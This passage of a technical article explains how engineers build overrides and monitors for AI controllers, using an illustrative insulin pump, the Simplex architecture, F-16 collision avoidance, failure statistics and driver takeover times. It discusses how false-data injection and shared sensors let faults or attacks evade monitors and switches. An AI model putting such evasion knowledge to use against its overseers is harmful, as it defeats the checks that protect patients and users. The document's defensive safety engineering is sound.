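| Hard-wired | A button, a switch and wiring | Any software fault or remote attack | A welded contact; a need for something other than a stop |
| Separate processor | A second chip, board space, battery drain, more software to verify | Crash or takeover of the AI's processor | Shared power, sensors or update channel |
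| Same processor | Little hardware, but the hypervisor's isolation needs proof | A crash or attack confined to the AI's virtual machine | A fault in the chip or its power supply; a flaw in the hypervisor |

For the pump, the sensible choice is probably a hard-wired stop plus a separate processor that can run the fixed rate. If the stop added $5 to each pump and the processor $15 (illustrative prices), the parts would cost $200,000 across 10,000 pumps. Developing and verifying the second processor's software could easily cost more than the parts. A drone or a small implant may have no room for the extra chip. In that case, the same-processor design is much better than the touchscreen button.

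### The Simplex design

A stop button needs someone to press it, and at night the nurse may be at the other end of the ward. An automatic switch can cover the gap. The usual design is the *Simplex architecture*, which engineers first proposed as a way of testing new, complex controllers on dangerous equipment. It is a form of *run-time assurance*, the practice of checking an unverified controller's commands while the device is running. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give a tutorial on the method. It has an untrusted controller (here the AI), a simple trusted controller, and a switch, which work together like this:

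1. The AI proposes a command.
2. The switch reads the state of the device and uses a model of it to predict where the command would lead.
3. The switch checks whether the trusted controller could still keep the device safe from there.
4. If it could, the AI's command goes to the actuator. If not, the trusted controller takes over.
5. The trusted controller stays in charge until the device meets a release condition.

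The trusted controller doesn't have to perform the task as well as the AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. A pump's trusted controller might only be able to deliver a fixed rate or stop delivery.

The safety argument does not depend on how the AI works, so, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers need not repeat the verification when the AI changes. This matters a lot to a manufacturer that retrains its controller every few months. They also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with run-time assurance.

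The condition for returning control to the AI needs care. An *unlatched* switch returns control as soon as the danger has passed, while a *latched* one also requires something else, such as a person's decision. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the traditional version, the trusted controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over. The paper's own version returns control automatically and retrains the neural network after it has proposed something unsafe. One of the paper's case studies is an artificial pancreas, which is closely related to the example pump.

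Returning control to the AI automatically seems acceptable after it reaches a limit once, but not after repeated switching or a suspected attack. Retraining the AI at the bedside is harder to accept because nobody vets the new version.

A manual override also has to act downstream of the switch between controllers, because that switch can fail. On the pump, the hard-wired button should cut power to the motor no matter which controller is sending the rate.

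### The switching condition

Designers have to distinguish allowed states from recoverable ones. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car heading for a wall at 100 miles an hour is still in an allowed state when it is two feet away, because it has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. A state is recoverable only if the trusted controller can keep the device in allowed states from then on.

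Let *x* be the present state, *u* the command that the AI proposes, Δ the time until the next decision, and δ the time the trusted controller needs to take effect after the switch has acted. Let *F*(*x*, *u*, *t*) be the state that the model predicts after time *t* under command *u*, and let *R* be the recoverable set. The switch accepts the AI's command only if

*F*(*x*, *u*, Δ + δ) ∈ *R*

and the device stays within the allowed set on the way there. The reason for adding the two times is that the switch can't reject the next command until Δ has passed, and the present command goes on acting for a further δ during the changeover. If the device starts in *R* and the check passes at each step, the trusted controller will always take over from a state that it can handle.

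A hypothetical warehouse cart shows why the delay matters. It moves at 2 metres a second and its trusted controller brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 1 metre to stop (speed squared, divided by twice the braking rate). If Δ and δ are both 0.1 seconds, the cart covers another 0.4 metres before braking begins. The command "carry on at this speed" is therefore acceptable only if the obstacle is at least 1.4 metres away. A designer who forgot δ would set the limit at 1.2 metres. In the worst case, the cart would then start braking with 0.8 metres left and hit the obstacle at about 0.9 metres a second.

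For a cart, *R* can be calculated with school physics. For more complicated devices, engineers compute it in advance, or the switch simulates the trusted controller's recovery each time it makes a decision. Computing it in advance usually gives a set smaller than the true one, so the switch intervenes earlier than it needs to. Simulation covers more states but must finish in time for every decision.

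A device can even use a backup controller that nobody has proved safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks during operation. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the backup proposes a complete path to a known safe state, and a monitor checks it. If the next proposal fails the check, the device follows the last path that passed. In one of the case studies by Mehmood and colleagues, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though they sometimes gave unsafe commands. Safety then depends on the checking software and the model it uses.

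### When the model of the device is wrong

The guarantee applies to the model, and it lapses if the real device behaves very differently. For example, the same cart may be able to brake at only 1 metre per second squared on a wet floor. If the switch acts on time and the trusted controller brakes as hard as it can with the expected 1 metre left, the cart still hits the obstacle at 1.4 metres per second, even though no component has failed.

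*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. The researchers imitated a faulty AI by reversing its steering commands for three seconds, and the switch checked one decision period (0.05 seconds) ahead. In 4,000 simulated runs where the robot matched the model exactly, the largest deviation was 0.98 metres, just inside the limit.

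They then moved to a more realistic simulator, with wheel slip, sensor noise and position updates once a second, and ran each setting ten times. For each look-ahead time, the table gives the largest deviation on a circular path across all the settings they tried.

| Look-ahead | Largest deviation from the path |
| --- | --- |
| 0.05 seconds | 3.28 metres |
| 0.1 seconds | 1.69 metres |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.22 metres |
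| 0.5 seconds | 0.81 metres |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.47 metres |

A design with a proof missed its limit by more than 2 metres once the wheels could slip. Looking half a second ahead fixed the problem, but Jäger and colleagues found that figure by trial in the simulator and have no proof for it. A look-ahead of 0.75 seconds was even safer, but it took control from the AI more often. They also report that the system protected a physical robot whose main controller was a network trained to imitate another controller's driving. The check was fast, taking 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst.

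The weak point of the example pump is the glucose reading. In the earlier illustrative figures, the patient needs 1 unit of insulin an hour, and each surplus unit will eventually lower her glucose by 2 mmol/L. We also assume that the trusted controller suspends insulin, the switch checks every 5 minutes, and a changeover takes 1 minute. A cautious recoverable set contains every state in which glucose, minus 2 mmol/L for each surplus unit, is at least 4 mmol/L.

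If a patient's true glucose is 6 and the controller is delivering 3 units of insulin an hour, a switch with a correct reading rejects the command after 25 minutes. By the time the changeover is complete, the surplus insulin is about 0.9 units, which can lower her glucose to no less than 4.3. But if the switch uses the same drifted sensor as the controller, and that sensor keeps reading 12, every check passes for 110 minutes. The surplus at takeover is then almost 3.9 units, enough to lower her glucose by 7.7 from a true value of 6, which would very likely kill her.

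The pump therefore needs a limit that doesn't use the sensor. If the second processor blocked any rate above 1.5 units an hour, a surplus of 1 unit would take two hours to build up instead of 30 minutes. The cap wouldn't prevent the harm by itself, and it would slow the treatment of genuinely high glucose, but it would give ward staff time for a finger-prick test.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) describes experiments on a simulated local power grid in which the safety limits held even when the researchers fed a neural controller inputs designed to mislead it. One would expect this, since the switch responds to an unsafe command in the same way whatever caused it. That reasoning does not apply to an attacker who can falsify the readings that the switch itself uses.

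The switch also enforces only what someone has written into the allowed set. In driving simulations, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that safety checks on the vehicle's movement weren't enough to keep the mission correct when the high-level commands were faulty. Similarly, a pump can keep every rate within limits that someone entered for a different patient.

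### Run-time assurance in aircraft

F-16 fighters have carried a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since autumn 2014. The untrusted controller in this case is the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS predicted a collision, rolled the wings level, and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

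Its designers put doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off for good. In a 1995 study of how late the system could act, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers chose to have it act less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Ward staff would probably also switch off a pump that needlessly reverted to its fixed rate several times a night.

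More recent flight tests used a gradual handover. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for experiments. The system mixed the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, and the backup's share rose towards 100% as the aircraft neared the edge of the recoverable set. The pilot tried to break through an altitude floor and ceiling and an invisible fence. The aircraft completed all 14 test points without crossing any of these limits.

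It did exceed its g-force limits by fractions of a g, because the real actuators were more complicated than the modeled ones. This is a small, harmless version of the cart on the wet floor. The VISTA can fly under AI control, but a human flew these tests, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. Singletary also runs a company that sells this kind of safety software.

Mixing a controller's commands with those of a backup makes sense when the controller is a competent pilot who has come too close to a limit. It is less attractive when an attacker may have taken over the controller, because the attacker keeps partial control until the device is almost at the limit. For a pump, it is better to switch fully to the backup.

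### How often the stop will already be broken

An emergency stop is rarely used, so it can be broken for months before anyone finds out. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure. If such failures occur at a constant rate λ and the stop works just after each test, the probability that it has failed by time *t* after a test is roughly λ*t*, as long as this is small. With tests at intervals of *T*, the probability rises from zero to λ*T* just before the next test. Its average, about λ*T*/2, is the *average probability of failure on demand*, which is the chance that the stop doesn't work when someone needs it.

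This example assumes an illustrative λ of one failure per million hours. With yearly tests, *T* is 8,760 hours and the average probability that a press fails is 0.0044, or about one in 230. Monthly tests reduce it to 0.00037, or about one in 2,700.

Adding a second channel helps much less if some failures disable both channels together. If the channels always failed independently, the probability that both have failed would be the average of (λ*t*)² over a year, which is λ²*T*²/3, or about 0.00003. If 10% of failures are instead common-cause failures that disable both, those alone contribute 0.1 × λ*T*/2, or 0.00044. The remaining, independent failures contribute only 0.00002, so the total is about 0.0005, nearly all of it from common-cause failures.

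| Arrangement | Average probability of failure on demand | Pumps out of 10,000 with no working stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One channel, yearly test | 0.0044 | 44 |
| One channel, monthly test | 0.00037 | 4 |
| Two fully independent channels, yearly test | 0.00003 | 0.3 |
| Two channels, 10% common cause, yearly test | 0.0005 | 5 |
| Two channels, 10% common cause, monthly test | 0.00004 | 0.4 |

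Testing one channel every month is slightly better here than adding a second channel and testing both once a year. But if each test takes a minute, the 11 extra tests a year on 10,000 pumps would take staff about 1,800 hours. Adding a third channel with the same common causes would achieve almost nothing, because the 10% of failures that come from those causes would remain. Reducing that share requires channels with different power, wiring and kinds of switch, and ideally different people writing any software.

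The figures also hold only if the test finds every failure. If it misses one failure in ten, because the nurse checks that the screen responds but not that the motor stops, the missed failures accumulate over the life of the pump. Over ten years they add 0.0044 to the average for a single channel, which cancels the whole benefit of monthly testing.

There are two further reasons to treat such numbers as optimistic. First, they cover only random faults, such as worn contacts. Programming errors in the stop and attacks that disable it don't occur at a constant rate, and either can affect all 10,000 pumps on the same night. Second, the formula assumes that the emergency and the stop's failure are unrelated, but a spilled drink that shorts out the controller may short out the stop as well.

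Common-cause failures are a bigger problem with learned components. Two copies of the same neural network will make the same mistake about the same unfamiliar patient, so the common-cause share of such faults is close to 100%. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that conventional redundancy remains vulnerable to the correlated faults and design faults that are common in learned components, and gives this as a reason to combine different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. The Simplex architecture builds on this idea.

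### Functional-safety standards for AI

*Functional safety* is the engineering discipline concerned with safety functions that must work when called on. Its general standard, IEC 61508, groups rarely used safety functions by their average probability of failure on demand. The single channel with yearly tests, at 0.0044, would fall in the band for safety integrity level 2 (0.001 to 0.01), and the single channel with monthly tests would fall in the band for level 3 (0.0001 to 0.001). To claim either level, the channel must also meet the standard's requirements for its design and development process.

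Engineers cannot assign a learned controller a failure rate (λ) as they can a relay, because its dangerous outputs come from its training and inputs rather than from wear. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, addresses this partly by classifying how a system uses AI. The classes include uses where the AI carries out the safety function and uses where it has no part in that function and is separated enough that it cannot interfere. The report offers guidance and sets no requirements.

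ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI safety only in road vehicles. ISO and IEC have been preparing a separate specification, TS 22440, to follow the more general TR 5469, although people sometimes treat ISO/PAS 8800 as its successor. ASTM F3269 covers unmanned aircraft, and Hobbs and colleagues describe it as the first ASTM standard for run-time assurance. It builds on the Simplex design, and a later edition allows other kinds of filter.

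Separating the override from the AI lets the pump's maker use ordinary functional-safety methods to cover the stop button, the second processor and the fixed rate, without proving anything about the neural network. This argument holds only if those parts would keep the patient safe whatever rate the AI requested. They would not do so if they shared a glucose sensor with the AI and the rate had no cap.

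## Detecting that the AI has failed or been compromised

The example pump's second processor can switch a patient to the fixed rate, but only after a monitor or a person has detected a problem. The learned controller gives no error signal of its own, but a monitor can check the size of the output, compare the sensor reading with other evidence, measure how unusual the input is, or test whether anyone has altered the software and model files.

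### Fixed limits on output

A fixed limit, such as the pump's cap of 1.5 units an hour, works the same way whether the bad command comes from a defect, a drifted sensor or an attacker. *GlucOS* (2024), a security design for automated insulin delivery, tested limits on an algorithm designed to give simulated patients ten times the insulin they needed. The patients' glucose readings still stayed in the target range more than 70% of the time on average. The protection also allowed a predictive model to improve control, keeping readings in range 86.84% of the time, compared with 82.48% for the simple safe controller alone.

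A dose limit does not stop a wrong dose that falls within the permitted range. A patient who needs 1 unit of insulin an hour but gets 1.5 receives 4 surplus units over an eight-hour night, enough to lower her glucose by 8 mmol/L. (This and all later figures for the pump are illustrative.) A second limit of 9 units in any eight hours would reduce the surplus to 1 unit and the fall to 2 mmol/L. But the controller would then have only 1 spare unit in eight hours to treat high glucose, and 9 units would still be far too much if her need dropped to 0.6 units an hour.

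The pump should also raise an alarm when the controller repeatedly commands more insulin than the limit allows. Either the patient's glucose is very high or the controller is wrong, and both call for a blood test.

### Checks against other evidence

Some bad readings are easy to catch by checking their time stamps. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) lists a recall of a glucose app that could log the same reading twice, which affected 126,271 units. A duplicate of a genuine reading passes any range check, but a check that each reading has a new time stamp might reject it.

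A second glucose sensor makes more faults detectable. If one sensor has drifted to 12 mmol/L and the other correctly reads 6, the disagreement is obvious, although the pump can't determine which reading is right. The comparison fails when both sensors have the same fault, for example because they came from the same bad batch. Staff can also provide the second reading. CISA advises industrial operators to train people to check AI output against alternative sensors, including voltage readings and the human senses.

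A physical model can stand in for a second sensor. The pump records the insulin it delivers, so it can predict how the glucose reading should change. In the drifted-sensor example, the surplus insulin from the first 30 minutes should lower the patient's glucose by 2 mmol/L (ignoring the delay before insulin acts). If the sensor still reads 12, something is wrong. In practice, this delay and the possibility of a meal masking the fall mean the alarm would come later.

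This check tests changes in the reading, so it cannot detect a constant error. If a sensor always reads 6 mmol/L too high, its reading would fall from 12 to 10 as the true value fell from 6 to 4, and the drop of 2 would match the model's prediction. Only a separate measurement, such as a finger-prick test, would reveal the error.

### Measures of unfamiliar input

The maker of an insulin pump can train five versions of the controller on different samples of the patient records and run them side by side. They might all propose about 1 unit an hour for a familiar kind of patient, but anything from 0.4 to 3 for an unfamiliar one. The pump can treat a wide spread as a warning. Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training examples, or use a network trained to reproduce normal data and raise an alarm when it reproduces an input badly.

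These methods suit situations that the training data did not cover, which is the failure that worries people most about learned components. They are much less likely to catch the drifted sensor. A reading of 12 is common among people with diabetes, so all five versions would probably agree on 3 units an hour. The versions would also agree on any mistake they had all learned from the same records. The methods can also flag genuine readings from patients with unusual bodies, some of whom may badly need treatment.

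### Integrity checks

An integrity check looks for tampering. At start-up, the device computes a cryptographic hash of each software and model file and compares it with a value that the maker has digitally signed. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. This check matters for a learned model because an engineer can't spot a malicious change by reading millions of numbers.

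The signature check passes a file that was defective when the maker signed it. It also misses an attack that changes the program in memory after start-up, unless the device repeats the check while running. If the AI's own processor runs the check, an attacker who controls that processor can fake the result, so on the example pump the second processor should run it. CISA advises operators to maintain a "known good state" so that they can tell when to restore a system from backup.

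*GlucOS* describes an experiment in detecting tampered commands, using a real insulin pump attached to a stuffed animal. The researchers modified the driver, the software that passes commands to the pump, so that it added, dropped and changed insulin commands. Their check detected every manipulation and raised no false alarms with the unmodified driver. It would not detect a wrong dose requested by the controller itself.

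### False but plausible data

An attacker can change the measurements sent to a device without altering its software. Mitra and colleagues call this false data injection and consider it the easiest attack to carry out on a model in use, and the hardest to detect. They studied 15 medical devices that use machine learning and found 11 vulnerable to it, with possible consequences ranging from loss of vision to death. *SAMD* (2026), which presents a tool for finding such weaknesses, gives the example of altering glucose data between a meter and a phone.

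The main example in Mitra and colleagues is d-Nav, a system that recommends insulin doses. False glucose readings would make its model predict high glucose and recommend too much insulin. The data came from public device descriptions, recall and incident reports, and lists of known vulnerabilities, which a language model combined into a nine-step attack scenario. The researchers do not report carrying out the attack on a real device, and they did not measure detection rates. They also had to guess the type of model in many of the 15 devices, so their finding that 11 were exposed is an informed estimate. According to the paper, the automated insulin-delivery systems then on the market did not yet use machine learning.

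In *Learning from the Good Ones*, some of the same researchers (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) used about eight weeks of records from each of 12 people with type 1 diabetes. They raised glucose readings to make a prediction model forecast high glucose, but kept the altered readings at or below 27.7 mmol/L, the highest value in the records. They then tested whether three detectors could identify the altered readings.

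A detector trained on all 12 patients missed more false readings in some patients than in others. If a patient's glucose is often high, a false high reading looks normal. Elnawawy and colleagues therefore trained the detectors on only the three patients whose predictions were hardest to manipulate. *Recall*, the share of false readings that a detector flags, rose by 27.5% for one detector and 16.8% for another, relative to training on all 12. The third detector, a neural network that examines sequences of readings, already flagged every false reading when trained on all 12.

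*ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to pacemaker rates and heart rates from thousands of intensive-care and emergency patients, using four attack methods and five detectors. Average recall was about 0.71, so the detectors missed nearly three in ten false readings. The new training method helped against most attacks but did slightly worse than ordinary outlier training against one (0.62 compared with 0.65). Under another attack, one detector's *precision*, the share of its alarms that are correct, fell from 0.60 to 0.39.

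Even these results may be optimistic, because the simulated attackers did not know a detector existed. Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that an informed attacker could choose readings that fool both the model and the detector, but they leave testing this to future work.

| Monitor | What it misses | Against false but plausible data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed limit | Wrong doses inside the limit | Still caps the dose, but may raise no alarm |
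| Second sensor | Faults that both sensors share | Works if the attacker cannot alter both readings |
| Physical model | Constant errors | Catches crude attacks; weak if the attacker knows the model |
| Measure of unfamiliar input | Wrong readings that look ordinary | Unreliable |
| Integrity check on files | Bad input and original defects | Fails, because the files are unchanged |

For the example pump, the best protection against false data is therefore a dose limit and a blood-glucose meter that isn't connected to the pump or the network. This combination is cheap, but it depends on someone using the meter.

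### How many alarms are real

Suppose that one of the controller's decisions in 10,000 is bad. A monitor catches 99% of the bad decisions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones. In 10,000 decisions it will flag the one bad decision almost every time, along with about 10 good ones. The share of alarms that are real is

0.99 / (0.99 + 10) ≈ 9%.

The ward's 20 pumps make 5,760 decisions a day. The monitor gives about six alarms a day, but only about one every two days is real. Bad decisions have such a low *base rate* that even a tiny error rate on the good ones produces most of the alarms. CISA tells operators to compare the false positives they expect with the base rate of true ones, which is good advice because they can't make that comparison from a supplier's "99% detection" figure.

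A second check can help a lot. The table assumes it has the same error rates as the first. The table also includes a single monitor with a higher threshold, which wrongly flags 0.01% of good decisions but catches only 90% of bad ones.

| Arrangement | Real alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share that are real | Bad decisions missed per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One check | 0.57 | 5.8 | 9% | 2 |
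| One check, higher threshold | 0.52 | 0.58 | 47% | 21 |
| Alarm if either of two independent checks flags | 0.58 | 11.5 | 5% | 0.02 |
| Alarm only if both independent checks flag | 0.56 | 0.006 | 99% | 4 |
| Alarm only if both flag, 10% of false alarms shared | 0.56 | 0.58 | 49% | 4 |

Requiring two independent checks to agree almost eliminates false alarms, but it increases the number of missed bad decisions from two a year to four. Raising the threshold removes 90% of the false alarms but misses 21 bad decisions a year, any of which could hurt someone.

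The benefit depends on the two checks making independent errors. If one in ten of the first check's false alarms also triggers the second, perhaps because both react to a large meal, only about half of the alarms are real. That is still much better than raising the threshold, because the number of missed bad decisions stays at four. If both checks use the same glucose sensor, they will also tend to miss the same bad decisions, and the second check adds little.

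A finger-prick test is about as independent as a second check can be. If a nurse tests the patient after every alarm from the single monitor, at five minutes a visit, the ward spends about half an hour a day on it. This seems manageable for one ward, if staff keep responding when nine in ten alarms are false.

The research detectors would be unusable on a ward at their experimental settings. For four of the five, Elnawawy and colleagues set the threshold to flag about half of the training data as abnormal. This made sense when half of those data were attacks. They kept the same setting for detectors trained only on genuine readings, to compare the training methods fairly. A detector that flagged half of all genuine readings would give the ward about 2,900 alarms a day.

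The arithmetic also depends on bad decisions being isolated and occurring at a steady rate. But a drifted sensor produces a long run of them, and a monitor that misses the first will often miss the rest. An attacker can also trigger false alarms until staff silence the monitor.

### A surgical device that gave no warning

If nothing is effectively monitoring the AI for faults, the first sign of one may be an injury. In 2021 the device company Acclarent added machine learning to its TruDi Navigation System, which shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. If the system shows a wrong but believable position, the screen may look normal.

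A Reuters investigation, carried in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), compared reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from before and after AI was added to the device. In the device's roughly three years on the market without AI, the FDA received seven unconfirmed malfunction reports and one injury report. Since the change, it has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. At least 10 people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of the cases allegedly involved wrong information about the position of instruments.

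In one reported case, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two other patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain, and both sued. A lawyer for one of them told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery." Reuters could not review those records or verify the claims in the lawsuits.

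Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the navigation system or its AI and any alleged injury. It says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong.

Integra is right about the limits of such reports. The FDA cautions that they often lack detail, several can describe one incident, and they cannot establish blame on their own. Tuoi Tre News also gives no count of operations before and after the change. Reports rose from about 2.7 a year (eight in three years) to about 25 a year (100 in roughly four years). If surgeons used the system about nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation would be roughly the same. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt people to report events they would previously have ignored. A rise this large is a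 good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the AI caused the injuries.

The same difficulty appears with robots. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late. A record of the missed grasp shows only the outcome, so engineers need evidence from each component to identify the cause. For a navigation system, this evidence would include the displayed position, the sensor data behind it and the software version, ideally with an independent check of the instrument's actual position.

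### Bounds, logs and thresholds

Investigators can use that evidence only if the device recorded it at the time. CISA advises industrial operators to log the inputs and outputs of AI components and of anything that relies on them. It also advises giving the AI an identity in the log distinct from those of people and other machines, so that investigators can trace its decisions. On the example pump, each entry could hold the glucose reading, the requested rate, the rate that the second processor allowed, and the motor's actual movement. At 288 entries a day, each pump would produce very little data. A copy should go where the AI's processor cannot rewrite it.

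The guidance also recommends safe operating bounds that can reveal drift, harmful changes to the model, or security problems. Operators can start with fixed set points and move towards anomaly detection for subtler faults as their processes mature. This order seems sensible because fixed limits are easy to test and anomaly detectors can raise false alarms. CISA is more cautious about AI that controls equipment directly, because problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". It says that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in industrial plants, and it leaves open whether tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate there.

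CISA calls for a return to non-AI control when the AI's outputs fall below performance and safety thresholds. It leaves the values of those thresholds to operators, who know their own equipment.

The monitor described above can be used to set such a threshold for the example pump. It wrongly flags 0.1% of good decisions, so a healthy pump gets about 0.29 false flags a day. If two flags in a day switched a pump to its fixed rate, the ward would have about five needless switches a week, assuming false flags are unrelated. If it took three flags, the ward would have about two a month. If the sensor has drifted and the monitor flags every bad decision, the third flag comes 10 minutes after the first. In that time, the controller in the drifted-sensor example delivers a third of a unit of surplus insulin, enough to lower the patient's glucose by about 0.7 mmol/L.

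Three flags therefore looks like a reasonable threshold for this pump, though a car could not wait 10 minutes. Meals and exercise would make false flags cluster, so needless switches would be more common than calculated here. The maker should measure how often they happen on recorded patient data before setting the threshold.

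## Making sure a person can take over in time

On the example pump, the monitor's third flag could switch the patient to the fixed rate automatically. The maker could instead have that flag sound an alarm and leave a nurse to make the change. Many overrides work this second way, and they protect the patient only if someone responds in time to prevent harm.

### The time budget

Five intervals lie between a fault and its correction:

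1. *Detection* lasts from the fault until an alarm sounds or another sign appears.
2. *Noticing* lasts until a person becomes aware of that sign.
3. *Deciding* lasts until she has chosen what to do.
4. *Acting* lasts until she has pressed the button or set the new rate.
5. *Device response* lasts until the device has stopped or changed over to its fallback.

If *T* is the time from the fault to the last moment at which an intervention can still prevent the harm, the override works only if

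detection + noticing + deciding + acting + device response < *T*.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and lists too little reaction time among the ways to lose it. The paper is conceptual and gives no times. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, proposes the time from detection to containment as a criterion for judging such systems. That criterion leaves out the time before detection, which can be the longest interval when a sensor drifts unnoticed.

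The last useful moment often comes well before any visible harm. In the drifted-sensor example, each hour of surplus insulin eventually lowers the patient's glucose by 4 mmol/L. Insulin already in the patient's body keeps acting, so if her true glucose starts at 6 mmol/L and a nurse restores the right rate after *t* hours, it will still fall to 6 − 4*t*. If the nurse acts after 45 minutes, it will fall to 3 mmol/L, which is dangerously low. With a 5-minute margin, the last useful moment is 40 minutes after the fault.

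These illustrative figures don't include the benefit of suspending insulin or giving sugar afterwards, which a nurse would also do. A blood test at 40 minutes might still look normal because much of the surplus insulin has not yet acted.

| Step | By day (minutes) | At night (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The monitor raises its third flag and the alarm sounds | 10 | 10 |
| A nurse notices the alarm | 15 | 30 |
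| She does a finger-prick test and decides | 5 | 5 |
| She selects the fixed rate and the pump changes over | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 32 | 47 |
| Glucose the patient is then heading for | 3.9 mmol/L | 2.9 mmol/L |

The nurse has 8 minutes to spare during the day but is 7 minutes late at night. Stopping the pump before testing would shorten both responses by 5 minutes, but the night response would still take 42 minutes, which is 2 minutes too long.

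Even the daytime result is unreliable if the 15 minutes is an average. The other steps take 17 minutes, so the nurse must notice the alarm within 23. Suppose noticing times follow an exponential distribution, with many short delays and a few very long ones. With a mean of 15 minutes, about 22% of delays would exceed 23 minutes (e^(−23/15)). At night, with a mean of 30 minutes, about 46% would. To miss the deadline only one time in 20, the ward would need a mean of less than 8 minutes.

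So at night the pump has to act before anyone arrives. If the second processor switches to the fixed rate of 0.8 units an hour on the third flag, the changeover is complete after 11 minutes and the patient's glucose is heading for about 5.3. Even if her need then dropped to 0.6 units an hour, her glucose would take more than five and a half hours to reach 3, so the nurse still has to come, but not within minutes.

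This works only if the monitor detects the fault, and it can miss a drifted sensor. The fault then goes undetected until the next routine finger-prick test. The cap of 1.5 units an hour allows more time for this by limiting the surplus to half a unit an hour, which extends the 45 minutes to three hours. A test every two hours would then catch the fault in time, whereas without the cap the ward would have to test every patient about every half hour.

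### How long drivers take

Many driving studies have measured how people take over from automation. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself while the driver does something else, but she must take over when the car requests it. Researchers often measure the time from the request to her first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. She may need several more seconds to gain effective control.

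Liang, Calvert and van Lint reviewed 100 articles on these takeovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2026). One earlier analysis of 520 cases found mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. Individual drivers also vary, usually with a long tail of slow responses. An earlier study of non-urgent takeovers found times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. A designer who allowed 2.72 seconds would leave many drivers without enough time.

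Liang and colleagues define the time budget as the predicted takeover time plus a buffer for the manoeuvre. In the studies they compared, the recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds and implied an average buffer of 6 seconds beyond the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm, so a longer budget is not always better. Liang and colleagues also cite evidence that a 7-second budget suits speeds of 100 to 130 km/h but is too long at 80 km/h.

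The best warning time depends on what the driver has to achieve. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites studies in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' warning, reacted most safely with 7 seconds, and understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. Some real cars give far less warning. In the road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two vehicles requested a takeover only about half a second before they left their lane.

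*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* (Sekadakis and Yannis, 2025) combined 51 studies and found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher braking and steering, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Takeover times were 64.7% shorter with an alert and 14.8% shorter with a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road, but 36.7% longer after urgent requests. This last result conflicts with the review by Liang and colleagues, which found that urgency generally speeds drivers up. The discrepancy may come from comparing studies with different roads, tasks and alarms, so the percentages are a weak basis for predicting how a new alarm will perform.

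Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, used a simulator to test whether drivers could take over in time to avoid a crash. They recruited 118 people aged 20 to 60 and analysed results from 113. Each person read a text for about six minutes while the car drove itself at 110 km/h. The car ahead then changed lanes, revealing a stationary vehicle 8 seconds away, as two faster cars approached in the next lane. Fifty drivers (44%) hit something, most often the first of the faster cars. Of the 63 who avoided a crash, 41 stopped or slowed sharply before changing lanes behind both cars.

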